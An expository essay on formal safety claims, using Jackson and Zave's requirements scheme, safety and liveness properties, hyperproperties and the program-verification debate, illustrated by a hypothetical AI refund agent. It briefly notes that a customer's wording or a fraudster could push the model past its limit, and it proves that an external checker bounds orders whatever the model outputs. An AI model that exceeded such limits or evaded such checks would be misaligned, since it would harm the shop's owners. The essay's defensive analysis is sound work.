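# Safety claims relative to a formal specification, and when they need facts about a system's internals

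## Safety claims, specifications and the boundary of a system

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a stated harm under stated conditions. Engineers make such claims about lifts, railway signals, aircraft and reactors, and increasingly about software that acts through an AI model. Some of these claims are about parts, for example that a cable carries a certain load or that a valve closes when the current fails. Others are only about how the system behaves towards its surroundings, judged against a written standard. "The controller is safe according to its specification" is a claim of this second kind. It is a relativised claim, which means it holds or fails relative to a named specification or formal model. A formal model is a mathematical object, such as a state machine, that represents a system or its surroundings in a proof. People read "according to" in more than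 one way, but on any reading the claim needs a specification, and nobody can write one without first deciding where the system ends and the rest of the world begins.

Most of the vocabulary for this comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what a system is for. Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, worked out the central scheme in the 1990s. Zave's *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* traces it from a 1992 paper to the condensed version in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000).

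### Machine and world

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) avoids the word "system" where it can, because some people use it for the computer alone and others include the users and everything around them. It speaks instead of the machine, which the engineers build, and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. Some events and states belong to both, and these shared phenomena make up the interface. In the lift controller example from *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), switching on the motor is an event in both the computer and the motor switch. A passenger giving up and walking away is an event in the environment alone, and the position of the disk drive's read-write heads is a state of the machine alone. Internals are whatever the machine does not share with the environment: code, hardware states and, in a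 neural network, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the network computes from a particular input).

The line between a system and its environment is partly a matter of choice. Jackson points out that for people who write an operating system kernel, the environment includes the other programs running on the same computer. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde advises analysts to count sensors and actuators as part of the machine early in a project and to shrink the machine to the software later. So whether a component is internal depends on where the boundary is drawn. For example, filtering code around an AI model is internal to the product that a company sells but external to the model.

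A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification is a precise statement of how the machine must behave at its interface, written so that someone can check whether it does. Jackson and Zave illustrate the difference with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor drops a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier to a halfway position, from which it turns by itself and carries the visitor in. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, but the two need not alternate, because a teacher may pay for a whole class first. The computer gets a signal for every coin and every push but none for an entry, so the zoo's requirement concerns an event that the computer cannot detect.

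Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must obey before it can serve as a specification:

- It mentions only shared phenomena.
- It constrains only events that the machine itself controls.
- It states its conditions in terms of what has already happened, so that the machine can evaluate them at the time.

The zoo's requirement breaks the rule about shared phenomena. It also cannot work as an instruction to produce more coins, because visitors control the coins.

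Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. Jackson and Zave express this as a formal model with two states, and note that observing two pushes in a row would refute it. Because entries can never outnumber pushes, it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. A visitor cannot push a locked barrier, so the computer must lock it whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins, before the next push. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again, which gives the specification a deadline of 760 milliseconds. This deadline comes from the turnstile's hydraulics, not from what the zoo wanted, so a different turnstile would need a different specification.

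The general pattern is a single line:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification, and W, for world, is the set of environment assumptions (Jackson calls it E). These are statements about the surroundings that the argument takes as given whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. Jackson stresses that this is an entailment and not the implication "if W and S, then R". An implication could be one more assertion about the world, true or false for reasons that nobody has written down. With an entailment, a critic who doubts the argument can find everything it assumes about the world in W.

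Van Lamsweerde calls such an entailment a satisfaction argument and adds that its premises must be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail every requirement. He also sorts the contents of W by how far anyone can rely on them. Some are laws of nature, some are hypotheses about conditions of use, such as that no driver uses the handbrake below −50 degrees, and others are expectations about what people or other equipment will do. The machine cannot enforce these expectations, and someone may have to write procedures for them.

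### An agent that grants refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent is a language model with ordinary code around it. It reads customers' messages and the shop's sales records, and when it approves a refund, it sends an order to a payment gateway, which moves money out of the shop's account. The owners want a limit on how much money they can lose this way in a day.

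- **R:** on any day, at most 1,000 euros leaves the account.
- **S:** on any day, the refund orders that the agent approves sum to at most 1,000 euros.
- **W:** money leaves the account only through the gateway, and the gateway pays each order once.

R and S concern different events, though they look so alike that a reader may confuse them. R is about money leaving the account, which happens at the bank, where the agent can't see it, much as an entry happens beyond the reach of the turnstile's computer. S is about orders, and it obeys all of Jackson and Zave's rules because the orders appear at the interface, the agent controls them, and whether the next one fits under the limit depends only on the earlier orders that day. Jackson also says that engineers must be able to break a specification down into statements of two forms, and S fits one of them: whenever a certain condition is true,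 the machine does not permit a certain event. Here the condition is that the next order would take the day's total above 1,000 euros, and the event is the approval of that order.

To check whether R follows, let A be the total value of the orders that the agent approves on a given day, and L the total amount that leaves the account that day.

1. By S, A is at most 1,000.
2. By the first half of W, all of L leaves through the gateway, as payments of orders.
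3. By the second half of W, no two payments belong to the same order. Each payment of the day therefore has an order of its own.
4. Each payment is as large as its order, and the gateway makes it on the day on which the agent approved that order. So the orders behind the day's payments are all among those that make up A.
5. A sum over some of the approved orders is no larger than the sum over all of them. Hence L ≤ A.
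6. From lines 1 and 5, L ≤ 1,000, which is R.

No premise supports line 4, because "pays each order once" doesn't specify the amount or the day. Suppose the gateway holds weekend orders until Monday, and the agent approves 1,000 euros on Saturday, 1,000 on Sunday and 1,000 on Monday. S holds on each day, the gateway pays every order exactly once, and 3,000 euros leaves the account on Monday. Line 2 is also slightly imprecise, because money could leave through the gateway on someone else's order, such as one from an employee with the same login. In full, W has to state that the gateway pays only orders that this agent has approved, each at most once, in the amount ordered and on the day of approval.

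Line 5 also assumes that every amount is positive, which S does not yet require. If an order for minus 500 euros could count towards the total, the agent could approve 1,500 euros of real refunds and still satisfy S. Since the agent controls its own orders, S should require every order to have a positive amount. With these readings of W and S, the derivation is valid. Someone who had merely found "if W and S, then R" plausible would probably have missed these gaps.

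The derivation also shows that S is stricter than R needs. If the gateway declines 400 euros' worth of approved refunds, the agent must still stop at 1,000 euros approved, even though only 600 euros leaves the account. The turnstile's specification is stricter than necessary in the same way, and Jackson and Zave call this inevitable because nothing can stop the entry once a push has happened. To avoid it in the shop, the gateway would have to report its refusals to the agent. The refusals would then be shared phenomena, and S could leave declined orders out of the sum.

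Another weakness is that the terms can be ambiguous. Jackson lists "payment" among the terms that mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. It may be unclear whether money leaves the account when the gateway reserves it or when the bank books it, and whose midnight ends the day. His remedy is the designation, an informal but careful rule for recognising what a formal term stands for. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. An explicit designation of "valve shut" might have exposed the difference, but none existed. Jackson concludes that a claim that a system meets its requirements cannot be more accurate than the rules that tie its terms to the world.

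### Runs, properties and conformance

S covers every day and everything that the agent might do on it. To make "everything it might do" exact, computer scientists describe a system by its possible runs. A run, also called a trace or an execution, is a sequence of states, one after each step. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and define a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all of its runs are in the set. Likewise, a system conforms to a specification if the specification allows all of its runs.

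Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a set of runs a trace property. One of their examples is the policy that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. An inspector can judge each run without knowing what the system does in other runs. S is also a trace property, because an inspector can check it by adding up each day's orders in the record of one run and comparing each sum with 1,000.

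A safety property is a trace property with a further feature, which is that any violation shows at some finite point. Alpern and Schneider's definition runs as follows. Let P be the property and σ a run outside it. Then there must be some finite beginning of σ, its first i states, such that no continuation whatever leads back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

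Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that beginning a bad prefix. For S, it ends with the order that takes the day's total past 1,000 euros. Nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run acceptable. By contrast, no finite record can refute the demand that every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund, because a customer who is still waiting may get one later. This demand is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. With a deadline of fourteen days it becomes a safety property, because any violation can be observed by the end of the fourteenth day.

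The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. First come, first served is a safety property, although breaking it usually hurts nobody, and people may die if a smoke alarm violates the liveness property that it eventually sounds. An agent that refuses every refund satisfies both S and the shop's R, which is why real systems have more than one requirement. The zoo also requires that anybody who has paid may enter, since otherwise a permanently locked turnstile would meet its specification. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this sort is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This split is useful in practice because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the refund agent, the natural invariant is that the running total for the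 day is at most 1,000.

Some conditions on behaviour are not trace properties. Suppose the shop wants one customer's bank details to have no influence on the replies that other customers receive. Whether a reply is acceptable then depends on what the agent would have written if the details had been different, which the record of a single run does not show. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions of this wider kind hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. A bound on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts requirements about robustness, information flow and knowledge as hyperproperties.

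A system that conforms to a specification has every trace property the specification guarantees, but it may lack hyperproperties such as secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing fixing which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit conforms to this one, because the original allows all of its behaviours, yet it reveals the secret. The secrecy condition still concerns only inputs and outputs, so it can be stated without mentioning the system's components.

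### The program and its platform

Nothing in W, S ⊢ R refers to how the agent works, and Jackson and Zave intended this. They remark in passing that machine phenomena the environment does not share are of no interest in requirements or specifications and matter only in programming.

The programming still has to happen. Somebody must show that an actual program on an actual computer satisfies S. Write P for the program and M for the platform it runs on, and the second step is

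P, M ⊢ S

Van Lamsweerde notes that logic programmers had used an argument of this form for some time. The second step adds everything the first left out: variables, memory, the instruction set and the clock. Combining the two steps gives W, P, M ⊢ R, which does not contain the specification, S. As Jackson describes the division of labour, the specification lets people who know the world reason about the requirement without mentioning the machine's properties, and lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the world or the customer's wishes.

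Jackson has few worries about M. A computer is a physical object, but its makers have built it so carefully that programmers can in practice rely on the formal description in the manual. When the manual describes an instruction as copying the value of one register into another, there is no doubt what the description means or that it is true.

The difficulty of the second step for the refund agent depends on what P contains. Suppose that ordinary code keeps a running total and blocks any order that would take the day's total above 1,000 euros. A proof of S then has to cover that code, the place where it stores the total, the clock that decides when a new day starts, and any other path by which an order could reach the gateway. It needs no assumption about the language model's output. Now suppose there is no such code, and the developers have only instructed the model to stay within 1,000 euros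 a day. S is unchanged, but the part of P that has to make S true is now the network with all its weights, and the proof must show that no sequence of customer messages takes the day's total above the limit. Jackson's confidence in the manual still covers each multiplication the chip carries out, but no manual describes how those multiplications lead to the approval of a refund.

The argument for R also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the language model alone, the code that blocks orders moves from P to W, as a fact about the model's surroundings. The argument then needs no specification of the model, but it relies more on W. The code still has to work, and someone still has to check it, because moving the boundary changes nothing in the shop.

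### Content, truth-maker and evidence

Suppose an engineer at the shop asserts S. The content of her claim is that the orders approved on any day sum to at most 1,000 euros. This is about orders, amounts and days, and it would be the same if a clerk with a notepad did the agent's job.

Philosophers call whatever in the world makes a statement true its truth-maker. The truth-maker for the claim can differ from shop to shop. In one shop it may be the code that keeps the running total. In another it may be the language model's trained tendency to follow its instructions. In a third, the agent would approve any refund, and S has held only because about ten customers a day ask for one and none of them wants more than 80 euros. Jackson requires that engineers be able to show, without appealing to properties of the environment, that a specification is satisfiable. By that standard, the third shop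 has no argument for S, because it can show only that S has held so far.

As evidence, the engineer might offer the logs of 200 days without a breach. All three shops could produce those logs, although a rush of returns after Christmas would violate S in the quiet shop, and a customer who found the right wording might violate it in the shop that relies on the model following instructions. She might instead offer a proof about the code that blocks orders. That proof refers to internals such as variables, storage and clocks, even though the claim it supports mentions none of them.

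Can a safety claim be stated without referring to the system's internals, as S is? Can it be supported without evidence about those internals? Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

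## What it means for a claim to be true according to a specification

Suppose the engineer tells the shop's owners that the refund agent "is safe according to its specification". The owners will probably take this to mean that they can't lose more than 1,000 euros a day, but whether she has told them so depends on what she means by "according to". She may mean a conditional, that the agent is safe if certain assumptions hold. She may be reporting the content of a theory, that the agent is safe according to the security team's analysis. Or she may mean that a formal model has a certain property, which logicians write as M ⊨ φ. All three claims can be true even if 3,000 euros leaves the account in one day.

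### Three readings

The conditional for the refund agent says that if the assumptions W about the gateway are true and the agent keeps to S, then at most 1,000 euros leaves the account on any day. In a shop whose gateway holds weekend orders until Monday, the if-part is false. The material conditional, which is standard in logic, counts as true whenever its if-part is false. So the engineer's claim is true in this shop, but so is "if the gateway pays each order on the day of approval, a million euros leaves the account every day". An entailment such as W, S ⊢ R doesn't hold merely because its assumptions are false, but it doesn't help the owners either, because the derivation is just as valid where they are false. To conclude that at most 1,000 euros leaves the account, a step logicians call detachment, the owners also need the assumptions to be true.

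Conditional claims are still useful. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) recommends them for human operators and hardware, whose reliability nobody can prove. For operators, the claim is that if the operator does her specified part, the system meets its conditions. For hardware, he replaces a condition P with "either the hardware has failed or P", which is equivalent to a conditional. He denies that this is a trick, because if a system satisfies the longer statement while P is false, the hardware has failed and a hardware engineer should handle it, not the programmers. By the same reasoning, the owners should contact the gateway company about their loss, not the agent's developers. The conditional claim establishes who is at fault for the loss, although it did not rule the loss out.

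A claim with the prefix "according to theory T" can be true even if the theory is false. According to Conan Doyle's stories, a detective lives at 221B Baker Street, but nobody infers that a detective actually lives there. Fictionalist philosophers hold that much serious talk has this form. For example, Gideon Rosen introduced a fictionalism about possibility in 1990, on which "there could have been blue swans" means that, according to a certain story about possible worlds, some world contains blue swans. A philosopher can accept the sentence without believing in possible worlds, as long as it is read with the prefix.

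For the refund agent, T could be a security analysis that contains the assumptions about the gateway and the specification S. "According to T, at most 1,000 euros leaves the account" is then true, because T entails it. Unlike the material conditional, the prefixed claim does not automatically become true when T's assumptions about the gateway are false. Even then, "According to T, a million euros leaves the account" is false, provided that T is consistent. But the truth of a prefixed claim depends only on the content of T, so nothing that happens at the bank can make the 1,000-euro claim false. That claim therefore does not entail that the agent is safe, just as "the auditor believes that the agent is safe" does not.

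A fictionalist is happy to keep the prefix "according to...", but an engineer wants to drop it, and people often do so without noticing. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) calls this habit the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. He thought this natural and even helpful while a mathematician is looking for a proof, since intuitions about the real thing guide the search. Once the proof is complete, the mathematician has to remember that the two are different.

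For the last reading we need an actual model. Let a state of M be a whole number t, the euros approved so far today, with t = 0 at the start. M has three kinds of step:

- It approves an order of a euros, where a is a positive whole number and t + a is at most 1,000. Then t becomes t + a.
- It refuses an order, and t stays as it is.
- Midnight passes, and t becomes 0.

Let φ be the property that the total t never exceeds 1,000. M ⊨ φ means that every run of M has this property. This holds because the total starts within the limit and no step can take it over. An approval can happen only if the new total is within the limit, a refusal changes nothing, and midnight sets the total to 0.

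This is a fact about M alone, and it would be true whether or not the shop existed. M contains no gateway, language model or customers, so the proof can't establish anything about them.

### The bridge premise

On every reading, the engineer lacks a bridge premise, a statement that the real system and its surroundings fit the model in the respects the argument needs. If she asserted the conditional, the missing premise is that the assumptions are true. If she reported a theory, the missing premise is that the theory is right about the payments. If she proved something about M, the missing premise is that the agent fits M. Barwise says of both axioms and models that there is usually no way to prove such a premise, at least not as mathematicians prove theorems.

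How close does the fit have to be? Barwise asks for an isomorphism, a mapping under which the crucial features of the model and those of the world correspond exactly, at least in normal circumstances. For safety properties this is more than the argument needs. Let Real be the set of runs that the real system can produce, and let α be a rule that translates a record of a real run into a sequence of states of M. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule an interpretation function. The bridge premise is then

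α(Real) ⊆ Runs(M)

This means that every real run, once translated by α, is a run of M. The relation is trace inclusion, as in conformance, except that α now provides the translation. Since M ⊨ φ means that Runs(M) ⊆ φ, it follows that α(Real) ⊆ φ. The inclusion only has to hold in this direction, so M can have runs that never really occur. For example, M has runs in which the agent approves a thousand orders of one euro each, and the argument still holds if the real agent never does this.

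A weaker premise, α(Real) ⊆ φ, is enough for a single property φ, but then the argument doesn't use M, and the engineer is assuming what she wanted to show. For a machine like this one, no weaker premise carries over every safety property of M, including those nobody has thought of yet. One of these properties is "the run starts with t = 0 and every later step is one that M permits". It is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite step, and M has it. If the real agent has all of M's safety properties, it has this one too, which amounts to the bridge premise. Some models also require that certain things eventually happen. Their safety properties carry over if every finite beginning of a real run matches the beginning of a run of the model.

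Like S, the bridge premise is about the system and doesn't mention any components. But it covers every run the system can produce in the surroundings the claim is about, including runs that have never happened. Every day so far in the quiet shop may match a run of M, but the premise is still false if the claim is supposed to cover the rush after Christmas.

How much M contains also matters. The M above supports a conclusion about approved orders, but the owners care about money. Suppose the engineer adds to M an account and a gateway that pays each order on the day it is approved. The shop whose gateway waits until Monday then does not satisfy the premise, because its records include a day with 3,000 euros of payments and no run of the larger model includes such a day.

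### The choice of interpretation

The words "suitably interpreted" matter because real orders come in cents, while M counts whole euros. If α rounds each order down, it turns a day's record of 1,000 approved orders of 1.99 euros into 1,000 orders of one euro. That is a run of M and it satisfies φ, yet the agent has approved 1,990 euros. If α rounds up, the total in M is never lower than the real total, so φ does limit what the agent approves. The premise is then harder to satisfy, because the agent has to stop after 500 such orders, at 995 euros.

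A bad enough interpretation makes any system fit the specification. If α translates every record into the run in which the agent refuses everything, the bridge premise is true of every agent and therefore useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the same problem for the simple mapping account of implementation. This account says that a physical system implements a specification correctly if its states can be mapped to the specification's states so that every physical transition has a counterpart. Such a mapping is easy to find for almost any system and any specification.

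Philosophers have tried to restrict the mappings. The causal account replaces the material conditional "if the system is in this physical state, it goes into that one" with a counterfactual about what the system would do. Anderson and Piccinini's robust account requires that the mapping survive small disturbances of the physical system. Both restrictions would help here, but neither would catch the rounding error, because it is causal and survives small disturbances. To catch it, the engineer has to fix α before looking at any runs and check that whenever the translated run satisfies φ, the real one satisfies what the owners meant by φ. Jackson's designations do this for single terms such as "payment".

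### Why confidentiality can get lost

Trace inclusion carries over every trace property. It can lose hyperproperties such as secrecy, as the system with the secret bit showed.

Clarkson and Schneider credit John McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of sets of traces. In one of McLean's formulations, a system is secure if, for any two of its runs t₁ and t₂, it also has a third run that combines the secret inputs of t₁ with everything the public sees in t₂. Someone who has watched only the public part of a run then can't rule out any of the secret inputs, because each is compatible with what they saw.

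Suppose the secret is whether one customer, Anna, has overdrawn her account, and the public is another customer, Ben, who asks why his refund is late. The model allows the agent to send Ben either of two standard apologies, whether or not Anna is overdrawn. The model therefore has four runs, which together satisfy McLean's condition. The real agent sends the first apology when Anna is in credit and the second when she is overdrawn. Both of its runs are among the model's four, so the bridge premise is true and every safety property of the model also holds for the agent. But Ben can tell from his apology whether Anna is overdrawn. To satisfy McLean's condition, the agent would also need a run in which Anna is overdrawn and Ben gets the first apology, and it has no such run.

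Refinement is the normal way to develop a program from a specification. It replaces the specification step by step with more concrete ones, each of which allows only behaviour that the previous one allowed. This process can turn a secure design into an insecure program without breaking any rule of refinement, a problem computer scientists call the refinement paradox. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* traces the problem to the fact that hyperproperties are not always closed under subsets, so a set of runs may satisfy a hyperproperty while a smaller set inside it does not.

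Some hyperproperties survive refinement, and Clarkson and Schneider characterise which ones. Observational determinism, for example, requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. Only a pair of runs can violate this, and removing runs never creates a new pair. An engineer could therefore prove it of a model and carry it over to the system by trace inclusion. However, an agent that varies its wording at random fails the condition even if it leaks nothing.

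If people want McLean's weaker condition, the bridge premise must hold in both directions, so that the real agent has all of the model's runs and no others. Even then, the agent can leak information. If it can send either apology but picks the one that matches Anna's balance 99 times out of 100, its possible runs are exactly those of the model, but Ben still learns a good deal about her balance. To rule this out, the model must also represent how often each reply occurs.

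### Can anyone verify a physical program?

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved that the programs in missile-warning systems were correct. Such a proof concerns the relation between a program and a model of the world. Smith says "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world itself. In 1960 the American warning system at Thule reported the rising moon as a missile attack. Its designers had not included moonrise in their model, and a proof in terms of that model would not have added it. Simulations don't help either, because they also run inside the model.

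Smith describes a proof of correctness as a proof that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He prefers the term "relative consistency" because the specification can be as faulty as the program. His example is a program that should factor a number C, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and it has a valid proof of correctness. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. This is a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and the written requirements.

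A system that works properly can also violate its specification. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer could claim the contract was broken after putting a running toaster inside or unplugging the refrigerator. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to model how the refrigerator will be used as well as the refrigerator itself.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further than Smith. He argued that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures. He held that a program, however, is a causal model of such a structure, and that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of verifying programs is "not even a theoretical possibility". In a passage that Barwise quotes, he says this is because computers are complex causal systems, and knowledge of such systems always carries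 the uncertainty of empirical knowledge.

The view under attack was Tony Hoare's 1969 claim that programming is an exact science, because in principle anyone can deduce the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise repeated this claim in his column, and a mathematician, Richard Dudley, wrote in to point out that he had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment", which already make the claim relative to an environment. Barwise answered that these words didn't settle the dispute, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right if Hoare meant the surroundings, but if Hoare meant the model, proofs are possible and are as useful as the model is accurate.

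Barwise argues that Fetzer mistook a limit of applied mathematics for a defect of program verification. He sees no more reason to doubt a theorem about a computer than one about anything else in the physical world, provided the evidence for the two models is similar. He thinks models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and understand them. He is far less confident about models of a whole computer system in its surroundings, which must include the users' beliefs about the program, their wishes and their skill with a mouse. He considers this much harder than modelling the solar system. His argument is convincing for processors and ordinary code, but it gives no comparable support to a model of how a neural network behaves, because people train networks without understanding them in the way he had in mind.

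Ladkin argues against the claim of impossibility using a specification that permits all behaviour, and so is logically equivalent to TRUE. Every program satisfies it, and the proof takes a single inference. The proof even covers the hardware, since the specification also permits whatever a burnt-out machine does. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) repeats the argument and adds that Fetzer went wrong by not considering specifications, and that one must also check whether the specification itself is correct.

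The logic is sound. One example is enough to refute the claim that nobody can verify a program, but not the claim that there is no *generally applicable* method. A vacuous specification, one that everything satisfies, is useless to the owners. "The agent approves the order or it doesn't" is certain, but it doesn't help them predict what the agent will do. Similarly, if M had every conceivable run, the bridge premise would be beyond doubt, but nothing of interest would follow from it. Each run that the engineer removes from M strengthens what she can prove about M, but also makes the bridge premise a stronger claim about the shop.

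Ladkin has a better case when the requirement is purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers. The only empirical question left is then whether the hardware works, which he covers with an "or" clause in the specification.

He also disputes Smith's remark that abstraction does "violence" to its subject. If I call my jacket red and don't mention its size or pockets, I have said nothing false. That is right about details a model leaves open. M leaves open what customers write to the agent, so no message can refute it. But a model in which the gateway pays on the day of approval excludes late payment, so it does not leave open what happens at the weekend. Omitting a detail is harmless if the model allows for every way it could turn out, but it is a false assumption if the model works for only one of them.

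In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) thinks that the dispute arises because the word "program" has two meanings. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. In his view, Fetzer shows that nobody can formally verify code, but wrongly concludes the same about programs. Hähnle also finds that a program has no definite meaning until someone chooses a semantic model for it. For example, if a Java procedure returns i + 1 and i ranges over all the integers, the result is always one larger than the input. But Java stores an integer in 32 bits, so for the largest value, 2³¹ − 1, the procedure returns −2³¹. Most verification tools still let the user reason with unlimited integers, because the exact behaviour is hard to specify and hardly anyone wants to rely on it.

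This choice could be expensive for the refund agent. Suppose the code that blocks orders stores its total in cents as a Java integer and allows an order if total + amount ≤ 100,000. With unlimited integers, it is easy to prove that the total never exceeds 1,000 euros. Now suppose the total is one cent and an order arrives for 2,147,483,647 cents. The sum wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is below 100,000, so the code approves a refund of more than 21 million euros. The proof is correct for the model with unlimited integers, but that model does not include this run. An attempted proof using Java's own integers would have failed and exposed the fault. Hähnle likewise holds that a proof is as certain as any mathematics once the semantic model is given, but that the choice of model is relative to a purpose, and people's reasons for it may be economic or political.

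A further objection is that these proofs are long and carried out by computers, which can fail, so a proof about a program seems to rest on a program that nobody has verified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arkoudas and Bringsjord reply that a separate proof checker can be a fairly small program, which is easier to verify than the tool that found the proof. Another reply is that Fetzer reached his own conclusion with a brain, which is also a causal system, so if using a causal system disqualifies a deduction, it disqualifies his. This seems fair, and physical machinery is no special reason to distrust a proof. But even a perfectly reliable proof about M establishes facts only about M.

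The most recent reply to Fetzer is by Paulson, who builds proof tools. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he concedes that theorems "about the real world" are theorems about mathematical models of it, in physics as in computing. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, and every simplifying assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a proof. He asked Gerwin Klein what people still test in seL4, an operating system kernel with a complete proof of its functions. The list includes code that the proof takes for granted, configurations outside the proof, timing, and whether the verified interface is the one the designers intended. The last of these tests checks for a requirement gap, and the others provide evidence for bridge premises.

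Fetzer is right about a narrower point than he claimed: nobody can deduce a contingent fact about a physical machine, such as "at most 1,000 euros leaves the account", from mathematical premises alone. Deduction is still useful, because once we add one empirical premise, the proof lets us be as confident in the conclusion, for all runs at once, as we are in that premise. Smith's argument holds up better. His complaint that there is no theory of the relation between model and world is too strong, since for safety properties trace inclusion is exactly the relation the argument needs. But there is no general method for finding out whether a given system stands in that relation to a given model, and this was the part that worried him.

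### Malfunction

If a real run is not a run of M, either the agent or M needs correcting, and the mismatch alone doesn't determine which. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, uses what people correct after a mismatch to distinguish models from specifications, which can have the same content. People revise a model that doesn't match its system, but when a specification doesn't match, they revise the system, because they have given the specification "correctness jurisdiction" over it. Suppose the agent approves 1,400 euros in one day. If researchers wrote M to predict what the agent does, M is wrong, but if the owners adopted M as their specification, the agent has malfunctioned.

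A system's mechanism alone does not determine whether the system is malfunctioning. According to the causal theory of function, which goes back to Robert Cummins, a thing's function depends on its physical capacities, as the heart's function of pumping blood depends on its ability to contract. If this theory is applied to artefacts, nothing can ever malfunction. An app that should block call centres but starts to block the owner's friends has acquired a new function, and a phone that gets warm during a long call has heating among its functions. Similarly, the refund agent's weights give it the capacity to approve 900 euros in a day and the capacity to approve 1,400, but these capacities do not determine whether either amount is an error.

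According to the intentional theory, a thing's function is what its designers or users intend it to do. This allows for malfunction and side effects, but leaves a puzzle about how a mental state in one place gives a function to an object in another. Turner suggests combining the theories, since a function needs something that implements it and intentions need people who have them.

People can call something a malfunction only relative to a specification. Suppose the owners of a company set a limit of 1,000 euros a day on the claims an agent approves, while the customer-service department specifies that the agent approves every valid claim under 50 euros within the hour. On a day with 35 valid claims of 40 euros each, the agent approves them all as customer service specified, and exceeds the owners' limit by 400 euros. Examining the code and the weights might explain in detail how this happened,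 but it could not determine whether the agent had malfunctioned until someone decided which specification had authority. If the owners' limit had been 2,000 euros, the same agent would have met both specifications.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that one copy of a program cannot be defective in the way that one light bulb from a good batch can, because all copies implement the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents this argument. If the hardware works and the agent still overspends, any other copy with the same code and weights would, apart from chance, do the same with the same customers. To fix the fault, the owners would have to change the design rather than replace the copy.

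## Guarantees that hold whatever the AI component does

The bridge premise for the refund agent covers every run the agent can produce, and the language model makes those runs hard to predict. An engineer could try to find out what the language model will and won't output, or she could assume nothing about it. If she assumes nothing, her formal model lets the language model output any order at any time and relies on ordinary code to restrict which orders reach the gateway. No order the language model outputs can then prove the formal model wrong. The formal model isn't vacuous, because it still constrains the ordinary code.

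### A checker that keeps the daily total

Put a checker between the language model and the gateway. It stores t, the number of cents approved so far today, and sets t to 0 at midnight by a clock that the language model cannot set. When the language model outputs an order for a cents, the checker follows a simple rule:

- If a is positive and a ≤ 100,000 − t, it sends the order to the gateway and replaces t with t + a.
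- Otherwise it drops the order and leaves t as it is.

If we count as approved only the orders that reach the gateway, the specification S requires each day's approved orders to sum to at most 100,000 cents. The proof is by induction on the day's orders. Let tₖ be the value of t after k orders, and let uₖ be the sum of those of the first k orders that reached the gateway. We show that tₖ = uₖ and 0 ≤ tₖ ≤ 100,000.

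1. Before any order arrives, t₀ and u₀ are both 0.
2. Suppose the statement holds after k orders, and the next order is for a cents.
3. If the checker sends it, t and u both grow by a, so they stay equal. The rule guarantees a ≤ 100,000 − tₖ, hence tₖ₊₁ = tₖ + a ≤ 100,000. Since a is positive, tₖ₊₁ is not negative either.
4. If the checker drops it, neither t nor u changes.
5. So the statement holds after every order, including the last one of the day.

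The proof uses nothing about a except that it is a whole number. The amount may come from a language model working as intended, from one that a fraudster has manipulated, or from a random number generator. It may also depend on everything the checker did earlier, because line 2 takes whatever order comes next. The proof does assume that the checker finishes each order before starting the next.

It also works for Java's 32-bit integers, which caused the earlier version of this code to allow a refund of 21 million euros. Since t stays between 0 and 100,000, so does 100,000 − t, and the code adds a to t only after checking that the result is within the limit.

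### Containment verification

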